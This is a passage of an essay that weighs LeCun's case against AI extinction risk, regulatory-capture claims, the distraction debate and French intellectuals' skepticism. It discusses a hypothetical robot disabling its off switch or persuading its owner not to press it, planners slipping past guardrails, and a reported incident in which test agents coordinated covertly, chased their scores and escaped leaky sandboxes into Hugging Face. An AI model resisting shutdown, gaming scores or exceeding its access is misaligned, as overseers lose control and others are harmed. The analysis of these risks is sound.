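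LeCun could reasonably say that a model trained by trial and error and connected to a proof checker is no longer just an LLM. He may well be right that text prediction alone won't reach human-level intelligence. But AI companies don't rely on text prediction alone, and people worry about the systems these companies actually build.

### Why would a machine want to dominate us?

LeCun's next argument would hold even if LLMs had no ceiling. He thinks the human desire to dominate comes from evolution, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily want to rule people. Our ancestors lived in groups where rank brought food and mates, so evolution favoured those who sought it. Orangutans are also very clever apes, but they live mostly alone and have much less use for rank than chimpanzees do. Engineers don't have to build an ambition for rank into a machine.

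LeCun and Bengio largely agree on the first part of this. In CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, Bengio says intelligence can serve very bad goals, whether they belong to humans or to the AI, but he doesn't claim that intelligence produces those goals. If intelligence and goals are separate, a highly intelligent machine won't necessarily be ambitious or kind.

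Stuart Russell's reply to arguments like LeCun's is again instrumental convergence. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*, reports Bengio's warning about machines with "preservation goals" of their own, and Russell's example shows how such a goal could arise without evolution.

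LeCun's natural answer is that nobody would build such a stupid robot, since an engineer could simply penalize it for interfering with the switch. A little arithmetic shows how far this works. Suppose the coffee is worth V points to the robot, and there is a 1 percent chance that someone will switch it off before it gets there. If it leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.99V. If it disables the switch, it gets V minus a penalty P. It will therefore interfere whenever

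P < 0.01V

For a task worth 1 point, a penalty of 0.02 is enough to stop the robot from interfering with its off switch. For a task worth 1,000 points, the penalty has to exceed 10, so an engineer who tested the robot only on getting coffee would have set it far too low for anything important. The engineer could forbid interference outright, but would then have to define it, and a rule against touching the switch would not stop the robot from persuading its owner not to press it.

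LeCun is right that self-preservation isn't inevitable, but it can arise without an evolved drive, as Russell rightly points out. The argument from evolution has two further problems. First, LLMs learn from text that evolved creatures wrote, which is full of rivalry, deceit and the fear of death, and a model that imitates people may imitate those too. Second, one species can destroy another without wanting to dominate it, as farmers can when they clear a frog's forest habitat to grow soy.

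### Objectives and guardrails

LeCun has a positive proposal for safety as well, which he calls *objective-driven AI*. The machine receives a task and imagines various sequences of actions. It uses its world model to predict where each one leads, then carries out the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = cost of failing at the task + cost of breaking a guardrail

For example, a kitchen robot could have a guardrail that heavily penalizes any plan that moves a knife near a person. LeCun thinks this is safer than an LLM. Developers train an LLM to refuse dangerous requests, but they can't try out every request, so somebody may find a wording that gets through. In his design, the machine would apply the guardrail to every plan before acting, however the user had phrased the request. In Seoul he was more generous to LLMs, saying that developers can fine-tune them not to give dangerous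 answers.

Critics object that designing the guardrails is the alignment problem in another form. Someone has to translate "don't harm people" into a cost function that a machine can calculate. Measuring the distance between a knife and a hand is fairly easy, but measuring manipulation, or a gradual loss of people's ability to correct the machine, is much harder. The cost also depends on the world model's summaries, which the machine learned for itself and which may contain nothing that corresponds neatly to *harm*. If the model wrongly predicts that a plan is harmless, the guardrail will let it through.

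Planning makes these mistakes more dangerous because the machine searches for high-scoring plans, including those the guardrail has scored wrongly. Suppose the guardrail catches all but one in 10,000 harmful plans. If the machine considers a million harmful plans, 100 get through. If harmful shortcuts score better than harmless methods, the machine will choose one of those 100. A more capable machine considers more plans, which makes the same guardrail less safe.

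LeCun could answer that societies have the same trouble with laws. Companies look for loopholes and legislators close them, but nobody concludes that companies will exterminate humanity. This is a good answer for machines about as clever as a company's lawyers. But LeCun expects machines to become more intelligent than humans, and the answer is less convincing for a machine that finds loopholes faster than anyone can close them.

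LeCun's design might, however, make alignment easier, although engineers would still have to solve it. In an LLM, the goals are scattered through billions of parameters, and nobody can locate them. In his system, a separate component would calculate the costs, and engineers could inspect and test it.

### Aircraft and leaky sandboxes

LeCun expects engineers to solve safety problems as they develop AI. In Seoul he said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so a machine with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and take over. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI would be safer than building jet aircraft. Early aircraft were very dangerous, but engineers learned from each crash, and flying became one of the safest ways to travel without anyone first proving mathematically that it could be safe.

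Aviation is a good model for failures that a society can survive and study. Investigators can work out why a plane crashed, but nobody could investigate an extinction. LeCun's argument therefore depends on smaller accidents happening first and teaching engineers what they need to know about the large one. Gradual progress makes this more likely, which is why that premise matters so much to him.

Strict rules also helped make aviation safe. Regulators approve an airliner's design before it carries passengers, and they can ground every plane of that type after an accident. At Sciences Po, LeCun said he wanted governments to regulate uses of AI, such as in health and transport, under existing law and to leave the technology itself alone. That would cover a faulty medical program, but it is less clear how it would handle a model that causes trouble during testing, before anyone has put it to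 use.

That is roughly what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. LeCun told Forlini that such incidents were "totally preventable" and that the agents had done exactly what people asked of them. He blamed the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments that should have contained the agents, calling them leaky and horribly designed. He also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of computer security.

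LeCun has a strong case about the sandboxes. If OpenAI had isolated the agents properly, they could not have reached Hugging Face, whatever they were trying to do. But people who agree with this diagnosis draw very different conclusions. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also blames OpenAI's management, but Perfil remarks that LeCun concludes there is nothing to fear, whereas Bessent concludes that companies must answer for what happens. An OpenAI safety researcher whom Forlini mentions also complained about the laboratories' poor security, and called it one of the main reasons AI may do "great harm to the world". If the safety of AI depends on good containment and the leading companies are bad at it, that is a reason for concern.

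METR's independent investigation, published in August 2026, makes it harder to accept that the agents only did what people had asked. METR found that about 1,200 agents, supposedly isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to find out how the test would score them, which nobody had asked them to do. Pursuing a score that is a poor stand-in for what the developers want is a standard example of an alignment failure, even if, as LeCun could say, the agents were only doing what their training had taught them to do. In this case, it led them to acquire access they weren't supposed to have.

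LeCun's formula for errors applies to sandboxes too. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, independently of the rest. The chance that none of them does is

0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30

so a sandbox that holds each agent 99.9 percent of the time would still leak about 70 percent of the time. Independence is the wrong assumption here as well, and dropping it makes matters worse, because agents that exchange messages can pass on a way out once one of them has found it.

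The incident also tested the off switch. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. The switch worked once people knew they needed it. That was soon enough for these agents, and the accident gave engineers a chance to make improvements, much as LeCun predicts when he compares AI with aircraft. But a more capable system might do more in a week, or hide its part in an attack for longer.

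### Not within three years

At Sciences Po, LeCun said that an intelligence greater than ours will probably emerge one day, but not in the next three years. He considers AI-driven bioterrorism and widespread cyberattacks unrealistic in the short term because he thinks only an AI superior to humans could cause the dangers Amodei describes. Carlsmith sets a lower threshold for dangerous AI, which a system could meet even if it couldn't handle a bottle cap.

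Three years is also a short time for a forecast meant to reassure people. It runs out in September 2029. If METR's time horizon kept doubling every four months, there would be nine doublings by then, and a horizon of 16 hours would grow to

16 × 2⁹ = 8,192 hours

or about four years of full-time work. If it doubled every seven months, as it did on average from 2019, the result would be about 565 hours, or 14 working weeks. Neither figure is a prediction, because Naam may be right that such measurements say little about messy work, and a model that spent four years' worth of effort on programming might still show poor judgment. But a person who accepts only the slower trend would still expect machines to carry out projects that now take an expert a whole season.

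Progress may also be speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, discusses a November 2026 METR study of Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. The uncertainty is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions. Even a threefold speedup would not be the sudden leap that LeCun rules out, but it would leave engineers less time to learn from each accident, and they need that time if AI is to become safe in the way aircraft did.

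LeCun says LLMs are safe partly because they don't understand the physical world, but his own company, AMI Labs, exists to build machines that do, and may hasten their arrival. Alliancy, reporting on the lecture, remarks that his world models therefore seem to be the ones people should worry about. If AMI Labs succeeds, the limits of LLMs will no longer be a reason for reassurance, and LeCun will have to rely on guardrails that nobody has yet tested on a machine more intelligent than its designers.

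## Do extinction warnings serve companies and hide present harms?

Many of the people who build AI warn that it could kill everyone. Skeptics with very different politics say these warnings benefit AI companies by advertising their products, attracting investors and helping the leading companies win rules that shut out rivals. Many skeptics add that the warnings draw attention away from AI's effects on jobs, surveillance, energy use and the concentration of power. LeCun criticizes the warnings as a defender of open software and competition, while several French sociologists and philosophers do so as critics of the whole industry.

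### LeCun on capture and open models

Regulatory capture often works through fixed costs. Suppose a law requires every AI developer to employ a safety and legal team that costs $5 million a year. A company with revenue of $50 billion would spend 0.01 percent of its revenue on this, while one with revenue of $50 million would spend 10 percent. The bigger company might welcome such a law, and would then have a reason to tell legislators that the technology is dangerous.

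LeCun was already making this argument in 2023, when he worked for Meta. The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown* reports that he warned that rules on AI research could lead to regulatory capture under the guise of safety. He blamed the "superiority complex" of companies that trust only themselves to develop AI. In a post quoted by Futurism, he said the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were the ones "doing massive corporate lobbying".

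LeCun made a different criticism of the scientists who warn of extinction. According to The Decoder, he told Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell that their "fear-mongering" gave ammunition to corporate lobbyists, which doesn't require the scientists to be greedy or dishonest. Economists call such an alliance "Baptists and bootleggers", after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on principle, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal competition one day a week. This is probably the most defensible version of LeCun's argument, but the scientists could still be right about the risk.

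LeCun's main worry is about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In November 2025, Anthropic reported a cyberattack in which hackers had used AI, and the American senator Chris Murphy reacted with alarm. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture," and said they were using "dubious studies" to scare everyone into regulating open models (Fortune, 2025). But the hackers had used Claude, Anthropic's own closed model, so the incident was poor support for a campaign against open ones.

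In his post against Amodei a year later, he traced the scaremongering back to OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 and compared Amodei to the Ottoman rulers who supposedly banned printing in Arabic to keep control of religious doctrine. NDTV points out that printers in Aleppo were already using Arabic type in 1706 and that historians dispute parts of the story.

Amodei is cautious about releasing model weights because a company with a closed model can monitor its users, cut some of them off and change what the model will do. He told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that once a company releases the weights, "it's entirely out of your hands." He also said that the open models of the time posed fairly limited risks. The difference in control is real, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. How much it matters depends on how dangerous a given model is, and we can't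 judge that from Anthropic's commercial interests.

LeCun's alternative is a free, open model that several countries would build together. At Sciences Po he suggested training it partly on the collections of France's national library, and admitted that the idea was "a bit utopian". Alliancy reports that several governments, including those of India, Japan and Vietnam, already support the project, which is called Tapestry.

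### An ideology or a sales pitch?

LeCun also blames effective altruism. In the same lecture he recalled that Open Philanthropy, a foundation linked to the movement, had helped finance Anthropic. He pointed out to Forlini that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation and sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister. LeCun thinks Dario is "totally into" the movement, though Dario denies being an effective altruist.

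These connections show that the people who worry about extinction know, fund and sometimes marry one another. Such close ties could make them slow to notice a shared mistake. They could also arise when a small group takes a problem seriously before others do, so they are weak evidence for or against the group's view.

Attributing the warnings to ideology also undermines the claim that they are made for profit, because it implies that the people giving them are sincere, however wrong they may be. LeCun calls Amodei "deluded" and says effective altruists in the laboratories suffer from "paranoia". Forlini cites a *Financial Times* report that staff at several laboratories have sought counselling or taken time off because they fear their work could do serious harm.

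His remarks on marketing also conflict. In May 2026, Angelo (2026) quoted him in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’* as saying that chief executives "have a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell". In October he told Forlini that saying AI could kill everyone was "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He could reconcile the two by saying that executives gain from claims about job loss, which make AI sound useful, but lose from claims about extinction. In that case extinction warnings are not good advertising, and the argument about companies' motives has to rest on investors and legislators.

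### The critical left

The news site Blast asks who profits when engineers resign, bosses demand guardrails and billionaires quote the Apocalypse. It argues that "existential risk" is deliberately vague, and that it attracts investors' money, lets the AI giants write the rules, and makes people forget the energy AI consumes and the jobs it threatens. Laurence Devillers, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, puts it more briefly in the headline of DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025).

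In *Bannir les IA voyous* ("Ban the Rogue AIs"), a December 2025 essay for the online magazine AOC, the sociologist Dominique Boullier lists accusations against OpenAI. One is that the company issues alarming statements about general AI to avoid discussing the generative AI it already sells. In his view, this confuses people about a distant future and distant responsibilities while use and investment keep growing.

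The rest of Boullier's list covers what he thinks the alarm hides. OpenAI had promised to spend $1.4 trillion over the coming years, 70 times its 2025 revenue of $20 billion. He accuses it of taking authors' work without permission, relying on badly paid workers to train its models, and releasing Sora, a video generator that can fake real people, without adequate safeguards. He thinks Sora may one day count as a "crime against humanity", and says nobody needs to wait for a supposed general AI to see the consequences. "Crime against humanity" is far too strong for a video generator, and it is an odd phrase from an author who complains about prophets who exaggerate until everyone feels powerless.

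The sociologist Antonio Casilli, of the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, has spent years studying the workers on Boullier's list. *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Casilli, 2024) describes how people help develop AI by labeling data, producing content and responding to advertisements, with little recognition or pay. On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley Park summit opened, Casilli published an opinion piece in Libération calling for urgent measures to protect such workers. He put their number at 150 million or more worldwide.

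In the abstract of a talk, *'Effective regulation' and the real risks of AI*, Casilli connects their situation to the extinction warnings. Sam Altman spent several weeks in 2023 asking policymakers for "effective regulation" of powerful AI, and Casilli asks why leading figures in the industry endorse such rules. He argues that the intense focus on existential risk often obscures privacy violations, discrimination and the rise of authoritarianism.

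Anne Alombert, who criticized the metaphors used to describe the singularity, objects less to the technology than to the near-monopolies that own it. She contrasts OpenAI with Wikipedia, where contributors argue about articles and check one another's work, and anyone can correct the result. OpenAI uses a culture that everybody produced but keeps its models closed. Alombert would probably like parts of LeCun's plan for a common model, although he is an entrepreneur and she is a critic of the industry.

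### Less regulation or more

The two camps disagree about what the state should do. LeCun would regulate only the uses of AI, under existing law. Boullier wants governments to exclude OpenAI and xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, from public contracts and from any contact with the general public. He would make the remaining AI companies legally responsible for content, much as publishers are, and thinks states could add stricter rules to the EU's AI Act. He also proposes that teams of researchers and ordinary users test the systems and collect evidence for court cases.

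LeCun also disagrees with Boullier and Casilli about what the companies are lobbying for. If LeCun is right, companies that warn of extinction should favour strict laws, because the burden of complying would drive out small rivals. Boullier and Casilli would expect these companies to favour rules about remote dangers, which cost them little now, and to resist rules on copyright, working conditions or faked videos. A single company could do both, but neither account would explain well why it supported a law that was expensive for the leading firms and spared newcomers.

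### Who gains from a warning?

A speaker's interest is a reason to discount what he says, and a small calculation shows how far the discount can go. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that AI is an existential danger. If companies would be equally likely to warn of it whether or not it was real, their warning carries no information and the listener should stay at 10 percent. If they would warn in 90 percent of cases where the danger was real and 45 percent where it wasn't, the probability after hearing the warning is

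(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.45) ≈ 0.18

or about 18 percent. To push the listener below 10 percent, companies would have to be *more* likely to warn when there was no danger. Hardly anyone claims that. So even complete cynicism about Amodei only returns a listener to the other evidence.

Some of that evidence comes from people with no product to sell. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented work at major AI conferences, most of them academics. More than half gave at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 percent wanted safety research to get higher priority. These researchers can't all be protecting OpenAI's market share, but the survey doesn't show that they are right. Academics can also gain funding and prestige when their field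 seems momentous, and their answers depend on how the questions are worded. An earlier survey of machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5 percent.

Others have given up or risked money to warn about AI. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Jacob Coxon probably gave up millions when he left Anthropic.

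Alexander, an American blogger sympathetic to effective altruism, also shows that Amodei's worry is older than his company. In October 2013, Amodei took part in a strategy discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the danger of superintelligence. Amodei did not yet work in the technology industry, and GPT-2 was more than five years away. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he spoke publicly about getting AI organizations to cooperate on safety as more of them joined the field.

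This is strong evidence against the idea that Amodei invented the danger to sell Claude. But Alexander goes too far in calling every version of the motive claim clearly false. A sincere executive can still choose which fears to publicize, when to publicize them, and which bill to support. Even The New Republic, in a hostile article about Anthropic, concedes that Amodei may believe his frightening stories, and then examines what companies do with such beliefs.

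The skeptics have interests as well. When LeCun complained in 2023 about attempts to restrict open models, his employer was giving away its Llama models and had much to lose. He now runs AMI Labs, which Alexander values at $3 billion and whose investors may like hearing that LLMs are a dead end. Nvidia made the same accusation against Anthropic in the summer of 2025, telling Fortune (2025) that "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source" would stifle innovation. Nvidia sells the chips that both open and closed models run on, so it gains when more people train them. Mistral has lobbied on AI rules too. Anyone who dismisses Amodei because of his shares should also dismiss these companies, and will then have to judge the arguments.

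### What capture would look like

The best proof of capture would be private documents in which executives called the danger negligible while warning of it in public. Tobacco companies did roughly the reverse, privately acknowledging a danger that they publicly denied. Without such documents, one can check whether a company supports rules that burden its rivals more than itself and opposes rules that would bind it most. The New Republic compares AI companies with oil companies that announced climate plans, partly because they feared compulsory ones, and kept lobbying against laws they disliked. It accepts that the AI proposals differ in important ways, but the comparison suggests judging a company by how it treats particular bills rather than by its general enthusiasm for regulation.

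By that standard, Altman's proposal to the US Senate in May 2023 looked suspicious. He suggested licensing models above some threshold of capability, and licences are a classic way for established firms to keep competitors out.

A law that Anthropic endorsed is a better test, because its text is final. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks and follow it. Smaller developers above the computing threshold have lighter duties, such as publishing basic information about a new model and reporting serious safety incidents.

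A rough calculation shows how few small companies that includes. Suppose a good AI chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour to rent:

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds ≈ 69 million chip-hours ≈ $140 million

A start-up that can't spend about $140 million on computing for one model has no obligations under these rules. The main burden falls on companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic itself, which is the opposite of what a simple theory of regulatory capture predicts. The law also doesn't ban open models.

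LeCun could make two fair replies. Anthropic had published its own safety plan in 2023, so complying with the law cost it less than it cost a rival that had to start from nothing. Computing is also getting cheaper, so smaller companies will eventually be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, though the revenue threshold will still exempt them from the heaviest duties. Both replies point to a modest advantage over other large companies, not a barrier to newcomers.

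An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, gave better grounds for his fear about open models. Its first draft required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, which nobody can guarantee once others have downloaded it. Legislators later limited that duty to copies the developer controls, and the governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Anthropic had asked legislators to soften the bill, which suggests it did not want the heaviest possible burden on everyone. The later Californian law does fit part of the left's complaint, because it deals with catastrophic risks and does nothing for the data workers Casilli describes.

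### An experiment on distraction

The complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is at least partly testable. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 recruits in total. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

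Each participant in the main groups read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about existential threats, another about immediate harms and a third about the benefits of AI, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

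Overall, people who read extinction stories cared no less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs than the control group did, as they would have if the stories had distracted them. The stories raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose slightly, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be chance. In every group of the third study, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

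In the second study, however, extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance across the three studies. With that many tests, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance even if there were no real effects. After the researchers corrected for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold, with a P-value of 0.051. In the third study, the same rating rose by 0.11 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The published P-value implies a plausible range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A drop as large as the one in the second study therefore looks unlikely among the people in the third, but a small one remains possible.

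The experiment measured the effect of reading five headlines once. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, and French readers might react differently from Americans and Britons. In the University of Zurich press release, Hoes says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Extinction warnings may also be too weak to distract the public from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns built on these warnings have not produced lasting public mobilization, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to grasp. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners who fear extinction therefore have a practical reason to talk about the harms that Blast accuses them of hiding.

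### Editors and legislators

Casilli and Blast are mainly concerned with institutions, which can neglect a problem even while all their members still care about it. Survey respondents can rate every danger nine out of ten, but a parliamentary committee has limited time. If it spends five of its 20 days of AI hearings on extinction, only 15 remain for everything else.

But the total isn't fixed. If extinction warnings lead the committee to hold 40 days of hearings and extinction takes 15 of them, present harms get 25, which is more than they had before anyone mentioned extinction. The experiments can't show whether warnings reduce the attention given to present harms or increase it. A better test would be to count hearings, research grants, regulators' staff and newspaper articles on each subject before and after the wave of warnings in 2023.

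So far, the evidence about institutions is largely argument. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Taken together, their work and Hoes and Gilardi's finding leave open how extinction warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

Some influential institutions have resisted being distracted by extinction warnings. *Big bang, low bar* discusses a 2023 *Nature* editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the British House of Lords called the apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. The committee still refused to rule out catastrophe. These statements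 show that influential people saw a danger of distraction, but not that policymakers had actually been distracted.

The French neuroscientist Romain Brette suggests that present harms and extinction risk can have a common cause. Treating them as rivals assumes that their causes are separate. In *On the existential risks of artificial intelligence*, he describes large companies as "profit robots" that maximize a fixed criterion, manipulate people through advertising and lobby to bend laws in their favour. The comparison is imperfect, because a company consists of people who can refuse an order or testify against it, and a court can dissolve it. But if he is even roughly right, a regulator who learns to control such companies would be addressing both present harms and one source of future harms.

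Some remedies would address both present harms and extinction risk. Independent testing could catch a chatbot that encourages a lonely user's delusions as well as a model that tries to escape its sandbox. Boullier considers talk of general AI a diversion, yet his proposed ban on OpenAI and xAI would slow two of the leading developers more than most laws that safety campaigners have proposed. Other remedies, such as better pay for data workers or tests for dangerous capabilities, mainly address one or the other, and these compete for money and time.

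## Why was dismissal so common among French intellectuals?

The French public worries about AI roughly as much as its neighbours do. Dismissal comes mainly from well-known experts and essayists, so national temperament does not explain it. For the experts, the best-supported explanations are distrust of American technology companies and a tradition of criticizing technology as a form of power. The weakest explanation is that the main English-language books reached France late.

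### What the French public thinks

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, in its *International survey of public opinion on AI safety*, the British Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation asked people in nine countries whether they agreed that reducing this risk should be a global priority. The polling firm Deltapoll interviewed 1,120 adults in France online, with a margin of error of about 3 points. Agreement ranged from 40 percent in Germany to 56 percent in South Korea, and disagreement was at most 13 percent in every country, so French respondents must have agreed by at least three to one.

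In Britain, Public First found that 48 percent agreed with the same idea and 12 percent disagreed, so agreement in France is probably not much lower. But agreement doesn't show that people expect to die. Someone who gives extinction a one-in-a-thousand chance could still want governments to work on it, and people tend to agree with pollsters' statements.

Poushter, Fagan and Corichi (2025), in *How People Around the World View AI*, asked more broadly about the growing use of AI in daily life. The surveys outside the United States covered 28,333 adults in 24 countries between January and April 2025.

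| | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 35% | 49% | 15% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |

In each of the three countries, between 82 and 85 percent of people were at least as concerned as excited about AI. More people in France than in Britain said they had heard or read a lot about it (52 percent against 41 percent).

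The French look gloomier on other questions. In YouGov's *Where do Europeans stand on artificial intelligence*, a study of seven EU countries from autumn 2025, 44 percent of French respondents expected AI to affect society badly and 31 percent expected it to affect society well, the most negative result of the seven. That study didn't include Britain, but YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared nine countries, including France and Britain, and found more negative opinions in the English-speaking ones. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* similarly reports that 46 percent of Britons and 35 percent of continental Europeans say AI already harms society. It also reports that between 41 and 45 percent of people in France, Germany and three other countries gave neutral answers or didn't know what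 to think of AI's merits.

The most striking French figures come from a 2026 poll that OpinionWay carried out for CeSIA, a French AI safety organization with an interest in the result. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that 75 percent of respondents feared losing control of certain AI systems, and 42 percent wanted to slow AI development sharply or pause it for a time. CeSIA does not give the sample size or the full questions, and "certain AI systems" could cover anything from a rogue superintelligence to a faulty delivery drone. The result is decent evidence that the phrase worries people, but little can be inferred from it about what they take the phrase to mean.

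### The graduates are calmer

Views of AI differ more by education within France than by nationality within Europe. Cluster17's *Le regard des Français sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025) reports a poll of 1,543 people, held from 4 to 7 February 2025, just before the Paris summit, on whether AI was progress, a threat or neither. Overall, 49 percent chose progress and 25 percent chose threat. Among people with at least five years of higher education, 60 percent chose progress and 15 percent chose threat, while those who had not finished secondary school were evenly split, with 37 percent choosing each.

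Two years earlier, in April 2023, Cluster17 (2023) found that only 8 percent of the French described AI as progress for humanity, compared with 15 percent of the most educated. The rise to 49 percent in the later poll is so large that a difference in the questions probably explains much of it, but graduates were more favourable in both polls.

French intellectuals therefore belong to the group that feels least threatened. This is a clue to the gap between them and the public, but it isn't specific to France. Poushter and colleagues found that people with less education were generally more concerned across the countries studied. People can also see AI as progress and still fear it. In the 2025 poll, 72 percent of the most educated wanted to regulate AI development, a slightly higher share than among the least educated.

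### Which intellectuals?

None of these polls sampled AI researchers, so the claim that dismissal was common among French intellectuals is based on the people who appear most often in the press and in bookshops, who may be a poor sample. A producer who needs someone to answer Laurent Alexandre will call Ganascia or Julia because both are known for answering him or people like him, and will rarely call a researcher with no firm opinion. It is well documented that the best-known French commentators were dismissive, but it is not known whether most French AI researchers agreed with them.

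Explanations based on French culture also fit two of the three best-known skeptics poorly. LeCun has spent most of his career in the United States, and Julia worked in California on Siri and its predecessor. Their arguments are mostly about engineering. A cultural explanation fits Ganascia much better, since he stayed in Paris and borrows from Roland Barthes.

Britain had skeptics too, including the House of Lords committee that, like Ganascia, called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. But it also had famous people who argued that AI might end humanity, including Good, Hawking and Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the subject respectable for many readers. For years, France had nobody of comparable fame who made this argument without also promoting a transhumanist future. French dismissal may therefore look unusual partly because few prominent French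 people argued the opposite.

A good explanation has to involve something that was stronger in France than in Britain or Germany. This rules out general explanations, such as the reluctance to think about death that Trippenbach and colleagues describe, since the British share it. An explanation is also more convincing if the skeptics themselves give the proposed cause as a reason for their view, since otherwise the link is a guess.

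Another problem with explanations based on intellectual traditions is that opinion can change much faster than traditions do. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden jump, after six years of polling, in the share of Britons who count AI among the greatest dangers to humanity's survival. ChatGPT had come out and scientists' warnings had made the headlines in the meantime, while British philosophy had not changed.

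### Bachelard's sponge

French students of philosophy learn early to distrust scientific-sounding images. In *La Formation de l'esprit scientifique* (1938), Gaston Bachelard argued that a familiar image can block understanding because it feels like an explanation. He cited eighteenth-century naturalists who compared air to a sponge to explain why it can be compressed. The comparison seemed sufficient because everyone knows what a sponge does, but it did not explain how air works.

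The phrase *intelligence explosion* can have the same effect. Readers who know what an explosion is may feel they understand why self-improving machines would improve faster and faster, even though proponents of the argument still have to show that the gains won't shrink.

Canguilhem, whose complaint about the term "artificial brain" Alombert took up, also contributed the idea of a *scientific ideology*, a doctrine that borrows the prestige of an established science to make claims far beyond what that science has shown. His examples included Herbert Spencer, who turned ideas from biology into a law of progress for whole societies. Kurzweil's extension of Moore's law to the entire history of life fits this description closely.

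This tradition explains the style of the French criticism well, and Alombert's use of Canguilhem shows that it influenced at least one critic. But it does little to explain why Britain differed. Karl Popper, who taught in London, made much the same objection to extrapolation in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), arguing that a trend is not a law and that nobody can scientifically predict what science will discover. British readers had this warning in their own language, and some of them still went on to found the study of existential risk.

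The tradition also justifies less confidence than those who draw on it often show. Bachelard thought that science advances by breaking with what came before, and anyone who agrees should distrust a forecast that AI will stay limited as much as one that it will take over. Canguilhem accepted that a scientific ideology may precede a real science of the same subject. Calling the singularity an ideology therefore justifies asking for better evidence, but not assuming that none will be found.

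### Technology as power

The other French tradition concerns who controls technology and what it does to the people who use it. Its most influential text is probably Jacques Ellul's *La Technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954). Ellul used *technique* to mean the search for the most efficient method in every activity, from farming to propaganda. He argued that this search had become autonomous, growing without anyone directing it, because each improvement creates problems that call for more technique and nobody can refuse it without falling behind.

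Ellul is an odd influence for people who say there is nothing to fear. In his account, humanity had already lost control seventy years ago, in something like the passive sense, without any intelligent machine. A follower of Ellul may find the fear of a robot uprising naive because it treats a loss he thinks has already happened as a single dramatic event in the future, but he has no reason to find AI reassuring.

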